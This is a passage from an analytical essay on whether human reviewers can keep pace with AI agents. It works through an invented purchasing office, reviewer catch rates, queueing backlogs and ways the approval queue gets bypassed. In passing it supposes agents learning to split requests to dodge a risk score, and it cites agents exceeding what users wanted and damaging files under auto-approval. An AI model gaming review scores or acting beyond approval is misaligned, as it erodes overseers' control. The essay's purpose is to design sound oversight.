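where w is the weight of each feature. In the purchasing office, the features of a request for a new tool might be the number of permissions, the number of systems it connects to and the pages of contract terms. A request with twice the median number of permissions, twice the median number of systems and a short contract scores 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 if all the weights are 1. The estimate is that it takes four times as much effort as an ordinary request.

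The floor at 1 keeps the short contract from offsetting the other features. In Naito's example, a submission with ten times the median on one feature and a fifth of the median on two others scores 10 with the floor and 0.4 without it. Multiplying makes sense where features interact. A patent examiner compares each claim with each cited reference, so doubling both quadruples the comparisons. Similarly, a reviewer in the purchasing office might have to check each permission against each system. The reference set stays fixed because continually updating the medians would make a general drift towards longer AI-written requests look normal.

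There is some evidence that countable features track effort. Naito cites a study of more than 200,000 applications to the European Patent Office in which applications with more claims took longer to examine. But nobody has validated a combined score of this kind against actual review times, so an institution has to check it on its own records:

1. Record how long each review takes.
2. Regress the logarithm of that time on the logarithms of the floored features, which gives the weights.
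3. Fit a second version that adds the features instead of multiplying them.
4. See which version better predicts reviews that neither fit used.

If the additive version performs better, Naito recommends adopting it. If no score predicts review time adequately, Naito recommends setting S to 1 for every item and counting the items.

Recorded review times are useful only if the reviewers examined the requests properly. If they approved the heaviest requests in ten seconds, the regression will underestimate how much review such requests need. An operator should therefore fit the score on reviews whose thoroughness it has tested, for example with seeded errors.

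Submitters may also adapt to the score. When the European Patent Office began charging for extra claims in 2008, the number of claims fell but the breadth of protection did not. Naito thinks applicants with AI tools may learn to optimise against a published score within a year or two. The purchasing office's operator has more control over who submits requests than a patent office does, but its agents could still learn that low-scoring requests go through faster. They would then have a reason to split requests, because the score multiplies permissions by systems. Two requests that each have the median number of permissions and systems score 1 apiece, for a total of 2, while the same permissions and systems in one request score 4. Splitting the request doesn't reduce the work for a reviewer who wants to know what the agents can do with both halves together. Scoring related requests as one item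 would remove most of the incentive to split them.

### The purchasing office's load

The rest of the purchasing office's arithmetic uses one set of invented figures. In week 0 the office holds 100 units of authority, and it gains 5 more each week, as in the week with the payment connector and the messaging tool. Each new unit creates 4 review items (say, who can use the new power, what it reaches, what limits apply and how to revoke it). Each unit held leads to 0.4 high-risk actions a week, and each of those is one item. All items take equal effort. The load in week t is then

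$$4 \times 5 + 0.4 \times (100 + 5t) = 60 + 2t$$

| Week | Authority held | Items from new authority | Items from high-risk actions | Total load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| 10 | 150 | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| 26 | 230 | 20 | 92 | 112 |
| 52 | 360 | 20 | 144 | 164 |

New authority accounts for a third of the load in week 0 but only about an eighth in week 52, so an operator should estimate the rate of high-risk actions most carefully before comparing the load with the office's capacity. If the true number of items per new unit were 8 instead of 4, the load would be 20 items higher every week. If the rate of high-risk actions were 0.8 instead of 0.4, the load would be 40 items higher in week 0 and 144 higher in week 52. This rate is also easier to measure than the number of items per new unit, because the witness records show how many high-risk actions took place.

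Real data can provide a rough check on the invented rate. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 998,481 tool calls, or single uses of a tool, by agents running on the company's models. Claude rated each call for risk, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. If the same share of the purchasing office's actions were high-risk, 40 such actions a week would imply about 5,000 actions in total, or 30 an hour around the clock. A few busy agents could easily reach that rate.

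The match is only approximate. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, and a purchasing office probably makes more commitments it can't take back. Irreversible actions aren't always high-risk either, since Anthropic counts an email to a customer as irreversible. Each call was also rated in isolation, so the ratings wouldn't reveal a large order that an agent had split into small ones.

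The office's authority may also grow faster than the fixed weekly amount assumed here. If it grew by 5% a week instead of 5 units, the load would start at the same 60 items and reach about 760 by week 52.

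## Measuring how much reviewers can handle

A reviewer who approves 200 requests in a morning may have examined hardly any of them. To compare capacity with load, an operator needs to know how many items reviewers finish per week, what they do with each item (the depth of review), and what share of faulty items they catch at that depth (the *catch rate*).

The catch rate can depend heavily on depth. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a test in which an AI model checked drafts, some of which contained one planted wrong figure. With one lookup, the model caught about a third of the planted errors, and with nine it caught them all. The model's instructions priced a lookup at three minutes. At that price, an hour of work covers 20 drafts with a third of the errors caught, or about two drafts with none missed. Both figures describe the capacity of the same reviewer. If errors are common,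 the quick check even finds more of them per hour, but it lets two thirds through. That might be acceptable for small orders that the purchasing office can cancel, but it would be a poor way to review a new payment credential. (The test involved no people, so it is no guide to human catch rates.)

### Approvals without review

Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of its commands. The company's seeded-error study tested how closely people read such requests. The 1,053 professional testers did coding work in an environment built for the study rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Each session included a planted dangerous command, but approving it did no harm because the study had changed only the text on the screen.

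The testers blocked the dangerous command 143 times out of 1,053, or 13.6%. An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The results overlapped as follows:

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers reviewed all 1,053 requests but approved 910 that they should have stopped, so counting completed reviews would overstate how much they can handle. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue or habit probably explains much of that fall. But testers who click quickly also reach their fiftieth request sooner, so some of the fall may be due to these testers making up more of the late reviews.

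The testers' 14% catch rate is a poor basis for planning expert review, because they had no stake in the code and the requests interrupted other work. A specialist who has an hour to examine a new payment connector is in a very different position. Even ordinary users seem to pay more attention to some requests than to others, since they reject 39% of the agent's plans, though some of those rejections may reflect a preference for another approach rather than a fault they caught. However, the planted commands were plainly dangerous, and experts may do worse than expected on subtle faults. Each tester also saw only one planted command, so the results describe the group and can't show which testers were careful.

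Anthropic published the study in an article announcing that the classifier would become the default, so it had a commercial interest in the comparison. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Its earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted.

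The study does show that reviewers can issue many approvals with very little review. Signs of effort can also mislead. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They tested the agent's code and looked at its results, but these checks did not turn up the particular evidence they needed to spot a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a redesigned display helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on accuracy. Because accuracy held steady, the time saved is a gain in capacity, but the added confidence is not evidence of a further gain.

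### Patent examiners who get less time

Better evidence on expert review comes from the US Patent Office, which sets how many hours an examiner should spend on each application. Every promotion to a higher pay grade cuts those hours by 10 to 15%, so an examiner at grade GS-14 gets about half the time of one at GS-7. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) used these promotions to study what happens when the same expert has less time.

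Frakes and Wasserman analysed more than a million applications that the patent office finished with between 2002 and 2012, along with the careers of about 9,000 examiners. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technology group, so promoted examiners don't simply receive easier ones. The researchers also compared each examiner with their own earlier record, which removes the effect of lasting differences in strictness between examiners.

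To check the quality of the decisions, they looked at inventions whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices use similar standards but spend more on each application. If American examiners were granting weaker patents, those offices should have allowed fewer of the same inventions.

| Pay grade | Hours per application in artificial intelligence | Grant rate, all fields, compared with GS-7 | US patents also allowed in both Europe and Japan, compared with GS-7 |
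|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | +3.8 points | −2.4 points |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | +7.7 | −4.8 |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | +11.5 | −5.6 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | +14.8 | −6.3 |
| GS-13, partial signing authority | 25.3 | +16.8 | −6.5 |
| GS-14 | 23.4 | +18.6 | −7.0 |

After Frakes and Wasserman allowed for years of experience, the grant rate rose by about 10 percentage points by GS-14, instead of 19. That is still large when the average is 68%. They estimate that if every examiner had as much time as those at GS-7, the office would issue 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year.

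Lack of time pushes patent examiners towards approval because the law requires them to grant any application they can't state a reason to reject, and finding a reason takes work. Showing that an invention is obvious takes the most work, since it often requires piecing together several earlier documents. As examiners' hours fell, a smaller share of their rejections were for obviousness. They also contributed a smaller share of the earlier inventions cited in the patents they granted, which suggests that they searched less. A purchasing office where reviewers must justify a refusal but can approve with one click has a similar default towards approval.

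Reduced supervision might also explain the higher grant rates, because the last two promotions in the table give examiners more independence and may have made them less careful. But grant rates rose after the earlier promotions too. Within a grade, they eventually fell as examiners gained experience, which fits examiners learning to work with less time better than it fits growing carelessness. The foreign offices are an imperfect standard because they also make mistakes. I still expect time pressure to account for much of the effect.

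The quality of harder decisions seems to fall most. In a later study of drug patents, *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation*, Frakes and Wasserman (2020) compared patents on active ingredients with "secondary" patents on features such as dosage, which are harder to assess. After an examiner's promotion, the share of secondary patents that the European office also allowed fell by about 10 percentage points. For active ingredients, the fall was about 2 points and could have been due to chance. When the US office gave every examiner two more hours per application in 2010, the quality of secondary patents improved. That change involved no promotion, so it strengthens the case that time was the cause.

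A GS-14 examiner completes roughly twice as many applications as a GS-7 examiner, but the two also make different decisions. An operator who sizes a review team by output alone would overlook that difference.

### Losing capacity without losing staff

A team's capacity can shrink while its headcount stays the same. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". Repeated approvals tire people, who start to rely on shortcuts such as trusting a fluent explanation. This can happen within a single session, as it probably did in Anthropic's study.

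Rare faults cause a slower decline in reviewers' attention. Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), point out that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people grow complacent. Suppose one in 500 of the purchasing office's requests has a serious fault, and each reviewer examines 24 a week. A reviewer will then meet a serious fault about once every five months. In between, approving every request is nearly always right, and the reviewer cannot tell from the work whether they are still paying attention.

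Reviewers' skills can fade over a longer period. Reviewers who once chose suppliers themselves know what a suspicious quotation looks like, but they may lose that knowledge if agents do all the choosing. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years checking contracts drafted by AI and no longer writes any. It recommends regular practice without the system, much as pilots must sometimes fly without autopilot. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) similarly suggests reserving some decisions for people.

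The evidence for skill loss among people who review agents is weaker than the evidence for fatigue. The position paper by Mitchell and colleagues relies partly on research into older kinds of automation and on developers' accounts of their own work. In reply to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, Mitchell and colleagues argue that judging search results is much easier than authorising steps in a plan already under way. The patent data offer some support for the objection, since examiners who stayed at one grade long enough became stricter. But those examiners were still doing their own searches, whereas someone who only approves an agent's choice of supplier gets no practice in choosing one.

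Each item can also take more work to review. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that was asked which two US presidential birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, leaving a log of 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, a reviewer would need about half an hour to read the log, not counting time to check it. If agents take on longer tasks but reviewers still spend the same time on each, reviews become less thorough even though the number of completed items doesn't change.

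### A procedure for measuring capacity

Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer, by level of risk and period of time. They also list measures to track, including time per item and the detection of seeded errors. An operator could turn their advice into five steps:

1. Write down what a reviewer has to check for each type of item.
2. Prepare seeded errors, and add past cases that experienced people have re-examined with plenty of time.
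3. Mix both into the real work at its normal pace, and make sure that approving a seeded error can't set off a real action.
4. Record the catch rate, the time per item, the override rate (the share of proposals that reviewers reject or change) and the number of approvals that somebody later has to reverse.
5. Raise the workload in stages until the catch rate drops, then set the ceiling below that point.

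The past cases in the second step show how much reviewers miss because of their workload. If they find a fault when they have a whole afternoon but miss it on a normal workday, the likely problem is time, and more training may not help much.

Seeded errors are the most direct test in the list, but they need careful design. People may disagree about what counts as a fault. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had three AI personas, standing in for human reviewers, judge the risk of 125 agent actions. Their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It therefore helps to have several people agree on a seeded error before using it. The test set should also include sound items that look suspicious, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every seeded error.

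Some seeded errors should have a correct result and a bad method. Passi and Singh observed a biology laboratory where an agent had to average the movement of a group of fruit flies. It measured only one fly, and by luck the answer fell within the accepted range. The researchers found the mistake only when they looked at how the agent had reached its answer. The purchasing office could plant an order that has a fair price but was placed without the required competing quotations.

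A reliable estimate also needs more seeded errors than one might expect. If a reviewer misses each fault with probability m, the chance of catching n seeded errors in a row is

$$(1-m)^n$$

A reviewer who misses a quarter of all faults still has about a 6% chance of catching ten seeded errors out of ten. Ruling out a miss rate of 10% at the usual 5% significance level takes 29 catches in a row. A team that sees four seeded errors a week would need more than seven weeks to collect that many, and measuring each of three reviewers separately would take about five months. Operators of small teams will probably have to settle for a team average, plus a closer look at anyone who misses several.

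The other measures give results sooner but are harder to interpret. Very short review times are strong evidence of nominal review, since nobody can read a long contract in ten seconds, but long times are only weak evidence of careful review, because the reviewer may have been doing something else. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, or that fail to rise when items become more complex. They also suggest tracking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes go up.

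A falling override rate could mean that the agents have improved or that reviewers have stopped objecting. Approvals of the coding agent's requests rose from 93% in the earlier of Anthropic's two articles to 97% in the later one, so the rejection rate more than halved. Those figures alone don't show which explanation is right, but a stable catch rate on seeded errors would point to better agents. Later reversals have the advantage of involving real faults, but they take time to appear and include only the faults that somebody noticed.

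Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers may reuse the data to judge performance. Reviewers may then game the measure, for example by leaving a request open on screen so that their review time looks longer. Mitchell and colleagues propose responding to a missed seeded error with a break, a change of task or more training, which seems better than a penalty.

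### Where to set the ceiling

Sending more items to a tired reviewer can make an institution less safe. Turan simulated a reviewer who catches every dangerous action for the first C reviews and then becomes less reliable. After ℓ reviews, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02 \times \max(0,\ \ell - C)\bigr)$$

With C at 50, sending all 125 actions to the reviewer let 39% of the dangerous ones through. Sending only the riskiest 72% (approximately) let 22% through, even though some dangerous actions then skipped review. Turan acknowledges that this follows from the assumed fatigue curve, which no one has fitted to real reviewers. The result shows why an operator should look for the point where its own team's errors start to rise.

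For illustration, suppose the purchasing office has three reviewers, each with 24 hours a week for review. The rest of their working week goes to breaks, training, unaided practice, seeded errors and follow-up. The operator tries four workloads and gets these invented results:

| Items per reviewer per week | Minutes per item | Team total | Catch rate | Faults caught per week if 1 item in 10 is faulty |
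|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 72 | 60 | 91% | 5.5 |
| 24 | 60 | 72 | 90% | 6.5 |
| 28 | 51 | 84 | 76% | 6.4 |
| 32 | 45 | 96 | 60% | 5.8 |

The catch rate holds up until reviewers have less than an hour for each item. The operator therefore sets the ceiling at 24 items each, which gives the office its capacity:

$$3 \text{ reviewers} \times 24 \text{ hours} \div 1 \text{ hour per item} = 72 \text{ items a week}$$

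The load in week 0 was 60 items. At 32 items each, the team would complete a third more reviews than at 24 but catch fewer faults. A cautious operator might set the ceiling a little under 24, because the drop begins somewhere between 24 and 28 and a small test can't locate it exactly.

The figure of 72 holds only for these reviewers and this mix of work. With one reviewer on leave, it falls to 48. If requests became more complex and took 80 minutes each, the full team could handle 54. The operator should also measure again after changing the model behind the agents, even if the new model is about as accurate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability, one system needed humans to review 39.2% of its work, and the other needed 29.6%.

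## Testing whether reviewers can keep up

The purchasing office starts with 60 items a week to review and enough reviewer time for 72. Its weekly load grows by 2 items each week while its capacity stays the same, so the reviewers will eventually fall behind. The operator needs to know when that will happen, how long items will wait, and whether those waits leave time to prevent or undo harm.

### How a backlog builds

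Romanchuk and Bondar calculate the backlog one period at a time:

$$B_{t+1} = \max(0,\; B_t + A_t - R)$$

B_t is the number of items waiting at the start of week t, A_t is the number that arrive during the week, and R is capacity. The maximum keeps the backlog from falling below zero, because reviewers can't examine items that haven't arrived. In week 0 the office has time for 12 more items than it receives, but it can't save that time for week 10.

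Load reaches 72 items in week 6. In week 7, 74 items arrive and 2 are still waiting at the end of the week. The backlog grows by 4 in week 8, by 6 in week 9, and so on, so (t − 6)(t − 7) items are waiting at the start of week t.

| Week | Load during the week | Items waiting at the start | Weeks of work waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 72 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 76 | 2 | under 0.1 |
| 12 | 84 | 30 | 0.4 |
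| 17 | 94 | 110 | 1.5 |
| 26 | 112 | 380 | 5.3 |
| 52 | 164 | 2,070 | 29 |

In week 12, load exceeds capacity by 12 items a week and the gap is widening, but the backlog is still less than half a week's work, so a manager might blame it on a busy month. An operator who watches only the queue may not react until it holds weeks of work, though they could have seen the problem coming in week 0 by comparing load with capacity.

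The calculation holds only if reviewers keep working at the required depth. If each of the three rushes through 28 items a week, the team can finish 84 and delay the backlog until week 13, but in the office's test that pace cut the catch rate from 90% to 76%. Romanchuk and Bondar's *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) describes how, when decisions arrive faster than people can verify them, reviewers have less time for each one and rely increasingly on proxy signals instead of understanding. Reviewers also tire, as in Turan's simulation, so R can fall as A rises. A real team will probably respond to overload partly by falling behind and partly by reading less closely. A short queue is therefore reassuring only if seeded errors show that the catch rate has held up.

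Items can also differ in how long they take to review. Naito applies the same equation to hours of review work instead of a count of items, which matters if reviewers do the easy items first. The 110 items waiting in week 17 would then be the hard ones. At three hours each, they would take more than four and a half weeks to review instead of one and a half.

The equation also leaves out any effect of the backlog on later arrivals. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026), a simulation of teams that combine people and coding agents, uses the same equation for problems that agents pass to people. In that model, agents pass on more problems as technical debt (shortcuts that make the code harder to change) builds up. In the purchasing office, mistakes that nobody has caught yet could similarly lead to disputed invoices and corrected orders, and the backlog would then grow faster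 than the table shows.

### Why reviewers need spare time

In practice, the number of requests varies from week to week. Because reviewers can't save unused time, quiet weeks don't fully make up for busy ones. Suppose the office's load averaged 72 items a week, equal to its capacity. If requests arrived independently, the expected backlog would be about 45 items after one year and about 90 after four. It would keep growing, even though the reviewers had enough time on average.

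Romanchuk and Bondar require average arrivals to be no higher than capacity, and they call this a necessary condition. It isn't sufficient, as the example shows. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, require arrivals to be strictly below capacity and show how waits depend on the gap. Their model treats the review team as a single reviewer whose requests arrive independently. The average wait before a review starts is

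$$W_q = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho} \times \frac{1+c_s^2}{2} \times \text{average review time}$$

Here ρ is the share of capacity in use, and c_s² measures how much review times vary (their variance divided by the square of their average). Under the standard textbook assumption about review times, c_s² is 1 and the middle factor disappears. The formula for several reviewers is more complicated, but it gives shorter waits if they share one queue:

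| Capacity in use | Average wait, one reviewer | Average wait, three reviewers sharing a queue |
|---|---|---|
| 83% | 5 review times | 1.4 review times |
| 90% | 9 | 2.7 |
| 95% | 19 | 6.0 |
| 100% | no stable level | no stable level |

Waits lengthen this sharply because reviewers need spare time to clear a burst. If an office with a steady load of 60 requests a week receives 36 extra at once, its reviewers can handle 12 of the extra requests each week and finish them in three weeks. If the steady load takes up 95% of their time, they can handle only 3.6 extra requests a week and need ten weeks, and another burst may well arrive before they finish.

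Sharing a queue helps because each item goes to whoever is free first. The office loses this advantage for new payment credentials if only one of its three reviewers can judge them, and the waits for those requests are then the ones in the one-reviewer column. Bartolucci and Vivo note that in practice the limit is often a small group of senior reviewers or specialists. An operator should calculate use separately for any kind of item that only some reviewers can handle.

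Bursts of requests make all these waits longer. The usual approximation accounts for them by replacing the 1 in the middle factor with a measure of how irregular arrivals are. If that measure is 4, the average wait for the single reviewer at 83% use rises from 5 review times to 12.5. Agents seem likely to produce bursts, because one new project can lead them to request a dozen permissions within minutes.

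Uneven review times have a similar effect, so a tool that saves time on average can still lengthen the queue. In an example from Bartolucci and Vivo, a task takes an hour by hand and an average of 51 minutes with an AI draft, including occasional long repairs when an error gets past the reviewer. When 0.6 tasks arrive per hour, the average wait is about 50 minutes without the tool and 60 minutes with it. The tool shortens the wait only above about 0.76 tasks per hour, where the team is so busy that the time saved matters more than the added variation. The figures are invented, but they give operators a good reason to record the spread of review times as well as the average.

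The formulas describe long-run averages, and a queue near full capacity can take many months to reach them. The purchasing office goes from 83% use to 100% in six weeks, so the table can't predict its wait in any particular week. It does show that the office will have too little spare time well before week 6.

*Little's law* connects the wait to the length of the queue. In a stable queue,

$$\text{average number waiting} = \text{average arrivals per week} \times \text{average wait in weeks}$$

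In week 0, 60 items arrive and each waits about 1.4 hours of reviewing time. Each reviewer has 24 such hours a week, so the wait is 0.058 of a week and about 3.5 items are waiting on average. The law is more useful for calculating the wait from the number of items waiting, because counting items is easier than timing them. If an office that receives 60 items a week has had 30 waiting on average over the past quarter, its average wait has been half a week.

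The law doesn't apply directly to a backlog that keeps growing. For the office in week 17, an operator can instead estimate the wait for a new item by dividing the 110 waiting items by the 72 that reviewers finish each week. If reviewers take items in order, an item that joins the back of the queue will wait about a week and a half. If they take the newest first, some old items may wait far longer, and the average wait won't show this.

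### Romanchuk and Bondar's rule in two forms

Romanchuk and Bondar's planning rule, which they call H-1, lets an institution's risk score grow by no more than k times the growth in oversight capacity. An appendix restates the rule for a queue:

$$\mathbb{E}[A_t] \le R$$

The paper presents this condition as an operational form of H-1, but the two can give opposite results. H-1 compares the growth of authority with the growth of capacity, while the queue condition compares the amount of work with the amount of capacity.

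The purchasing office breaks H-1 from the start, because it gains 5 units of authority a week and no capacity, and 5 is greater than k times zero for any k. Yet the office has no backlog until week 7. An office with capacity for 720 items a week would also break H-1 from the start, though at the same rate of growth it wouldn't fall behind for more than six years. This weakens the case for using H-1 as an early warning, even though seven weeks' notice would help an operator who needs to hire.

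H-1 can also miss a real overload, which is more dangerous. Suppose the operator of the purchasing office stops granting new authority at the start of week 17. Authority and capacity both stop changing, and zero is no greater than k times zero, so the office satisfies H-1. But the office still holds 185 units of authority, which lead to 74 high-risk actions a week, and the reviewers can handle only 72. The backlog of 110 items therefore keeps growing by 2 a week as long as nothing else changes.

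H-1 is still useful for planning how fast an office that starts with enough capacity should add more. Each unit of authority in the purchasing office permanently adds 0.4 items a week, so capacity for one more item a week supports 2.5 more units, and k is 2.5. At 5 new units a week, the office needs to add enough capacity each week to handle 2 more items a week. That requires one more reviewer every 12 weeks, with the first in place by week 6.

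Romanchuk and Bondar describe H-1 as a design aid and the queue model as an approximation, so neither is meant as a guarantee. The queue model is the better test of whether reviewers can keep up today, as long as the operator leaves a margin below full capacity. An office that fails that test is overloaded even if it satisfies H-1.

### Whether review comes in time

A stable queue can still be too slow. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a design for enforcing rules while agents run, proposes comparing the average wait with an action's *reversibility window*, the time in which somebody can undo it without the cost mounting. With several reviewers, the average wait is

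$$W_q = \frac{P_{\text{wait}}}{c\mu - \lambda}$$

where c is the number of reviewers, μ is the number of items each can review per hour, λ is the number that arrive per hour, and P_wait is the chance that a new item finds every reviewer busy. If the wait is longer than the window, review comes too late, however orderly the queue is. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight to be effective, and Besanson argues that this makes having a "human in the loop" a measurable property of the queue.

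In week 0, the purchasing office's three reviewers can together finish 3 items per hour of reviewing time, and 2.5 arrive. P_wait is about 70%, so the average wait is 0.70 ÷ 0.5, or 1.4 hours of reviewing time. Each reviewer spends 24 of the week's 168 hours on review. If those hours are spread evenly, one hour of reviewing time takes seven hours on the clock, so the average wait is about 10 hours on the clock.

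Suppose suppliers let the office cancel an order free of charge within 24 hours, and reviewers examine orders after the agents place them. At 83% use, the office passes Besanson's test because the average wait is 10 hours, which is within the cancellation window. At 95% use, the average wait is about 42 hours and the office fails, even though its queue is stable and its reviewers eventually finish everything.

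Using the average wait makes this test too lenient. Even at 83% use, about one item in eight would wait more than a day under the same assumptions. The formula's wait also excludes the review time, which adds another hour. For serious actions, the operator should measure the share of reviews that finish within the window. To catch nearly every mistaken order in time, an office needs more spare capacity than this test requires.

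Besanson's own example is of approval before an action takes effect. When an agent tries to place a purchase order of €50,000 or more, the software holds it for up to 600 seconds so that a manager can approve, refuse or change it. If nobody decides in time, the software refuses the order. Besanson insists on refusal as the default because approving unanswered requests would remove oversight exactly when reviewers are overloaded.

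This default keeps unreviewed actions from getting through the approval queue, but it can also block a lot of legitimate business. The purchasing office's reviewers need an hour for each item, so a ten-minute limit would block nearly every large order. The office could set a longer limit or keep someone on call to do a quicker check of these orders. The record-review queue has no equivalent safeguard.

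The reversibility test also links the number of reviewers to the rules for which items they review. If a nervous operator lowers the threshold from €50,000 to €10,000, the same reviewers receive more orders, and the large ones wait longer too. This may hardly matter when reviewers have plenty of spare time, but if they are already busy 95% of the time, it could push the orders that most need review outside their window.

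### When load grows by a percentage

The purchasing office's load grows by the same number of items each week, so regular hiring can match it. Naito shows that regular hiring can't keep up forever if load grows by the same percentage each year. Let load start at W₀ and grow at rate g, while capacity starts at C₀ and gains a fixed amount, aC₀, each year. Load catches up with capacity when

$$W_0(1+g)^t = C_0(1+at)$$

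Writing s for the starting ratio of capacity to load, C₀/W₀, and taking logarithms gives the time at which this happens:

$$t^* = \frac{\ln s + \ln(1+at^*)}{\ln(1+g)}$$

The time appears on both sides, so an operator has to solve for it numerically unless capacity is fixed. There is exactly one solution if s is greater than 1 and g is positive. After taking logarithms, the load side of the original equation rises in a straight line, while the capacity side rises ever more slowly. Load starts below capacity, so it must eventually cross it, and it crosses only once because the gap between the two curves bends only one way.

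Extra capacity has a weak effect because it appears only inside a logarithm. With fixed capacity and load growing at 30% a year, doubling the review team buys

$$\frac{\ln 2}{\ln 1.3} \approx 2.6 \text{ years}$$

The next doubling takes twice as many new reviewers and adds the same 2.6 years. Even a permanent 95% cut in load adds only 11.4 years. Slowing growth has a much stronger effect, because g is in the denominator. If growth fell from 30% to 15%, the time remaining would nearly double, however long it was.

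Suppose the purchasing office's authority grew by 5% a week instead of by 5 units. Load would pass the fixed capacity of 72 items in week 4. Increasing capacity by 2 items each week kept the original office in balance indefinitely, but here it would delay the overload only until week 8.

The mathematics is simple, so the argument depends on whether load grows this way and whether capacity can't. Growth of 30% could come from 15% more items that each take 13% longer. Naito notes that a leading preprint server received 33.5% more mathematics papers from January to August 2026 than in the same months of 2025, and that applications to the Japan Patent Office in December 2025 were about 2.7 times the previous month's. These figures show that AI can raise volume quickly, but not that the growth will continue at the same percentage for a decade. Naito also acknowledges that there is no direct evidence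 on whether the time each item needs is growing.

Capacity might also grow by a percentage, and if it grows at least as fast as load, load never overtakes it. Naito doubts that institutions can train reviewers that quickly and expects AI tools to raise each reviewer's output only by a bounded factor. This view seems right for decisions about new powers, which an accountable person has to understand. It is less certain for routine checks such as matching invoices to orders, where reviewing software may improve about as fast as the agents it checks.

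Naito's argument also concerns institutions that anyone can submit work to, such as patent offices and courts. Naito proposes a cap on the work these institutions admit to review, but accepts that review may keep pace where an institution controls its own caseload. The purchasing office's operator has more control over caseload than a patent office does. If every expansion of the office's authority has to pass through a decision point, the operator can choose how fast that authority grows and so control much of the growth in review load.

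## What happens when the backlog grows

If the purchasing office keeps gaining authority and nobody adds reviewers, the backlog reaches 110 items by week 17 and 380 by week 26. Delayed approvals hold up business, so people look for ways around the approval queue. Record reviews are easy to put off because no business waits on them, and meanwhile the agents go on using powers that nobody has examined.

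### Ways around the approval queue

Suppose all 110 items in week 17 are requests awaiting approval. Reviewing them properly would take the team a week and a half, and another 94 arrive that week. Suppliers are complaining, and the manager wants the queue gone.

Bulk approval is the fastest way to clear the backlog. At ten seconds an item, one reviewer could approve all 110 items in under 20 minutes. If one item in ten is faulty, careful review would catch about ten of the roughly 11 faulty items at the office's usual 90% catch rate, while bulk approval would catch almost none.

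The manager could also exempt a category, such as repeat orders from familiar suppliers. Exempting 30% of high-risk actions in week 17 would cut the load from 94 items to about 72, which the reviewers can just handle. But the office's authority is still growing, so the load would pass 72 again the next week, and the backlog of 110 items would remain. The manager would then have a reason to exempt something else. Each exemption also expands the office's authority, and it probably deserves more scrutiny than most of the items it removes from the queue.

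People who run agents on their own computers already make such exemptions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let actions go ahead automatically, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. The study covers only cases that went wrong, so it can't show how often automatic approval does harm.

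Under enough pressure, staff may let the agents act first and ask for approval afterwards. If a supplier's discount ends on Friday and the approval queue is ten days long, an agent places the order on Thursday. The request stays in the approval queue, although it now belongs in the record-review queue. Reviewers have as much work as before, but they can no longer stop the order.

Besanson's rule is to refuse any request that nobody answers in time. This makes delays more disruptive, which gives managers a stronger reason to ask for exemptions. An operator who adopts the rule should therefore monitor the list of exemptions as closely as the queue of requests.

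### Powers in use before anyone examines them

Suppose instead that the office installs its payment connector in week 26 and starts using it at once. The record joins the back of the queue, and reviewers reach it about five weeks later. By then the office has gained roughly 26 more units of authority, some of which depend on the connector. One agent has promised suppliers payment within a day in return for discounts. Another has received its own login to the connector. The finance department has closed its old payment process.

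On the day of installation, an administrator could have revoked the connector's credential in a minute. Now somebody first has to find another way to pay the suppliers, withdraw the promises and trace the extra login. By week 52, a new record would wait about 29 weeks for review at the reviewers' current pace, and the office could add another 144 units of authority in that time.

The delay also changes the question reviewers ask. They would have asked before installation whether the office should be able to pay suppliers this way, but five weeks later they are more likely to ask whether the connector has caused enough trouble to justify disrupting the business.

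Reviewers who take items out of order can miss a problem with the authority the agents were given. At the rate invented for this office, the connector's 4 units of authority lead to about eight high-risk payments in five weeks. A reviewer who examines those payments first may find each one correct and never ask whether the agents should have had the connector.

### How witness discipline erodes

Romanchuk and Bondar warn that an unbounded backlog degrades witness discipline into "delayed inspection". Elsewhere they warn that recording an action after it happens turns the discipline into "retrospective logging". A plausible path leads from one to the other and then further, though the order is an inference and an institution might skip a step:

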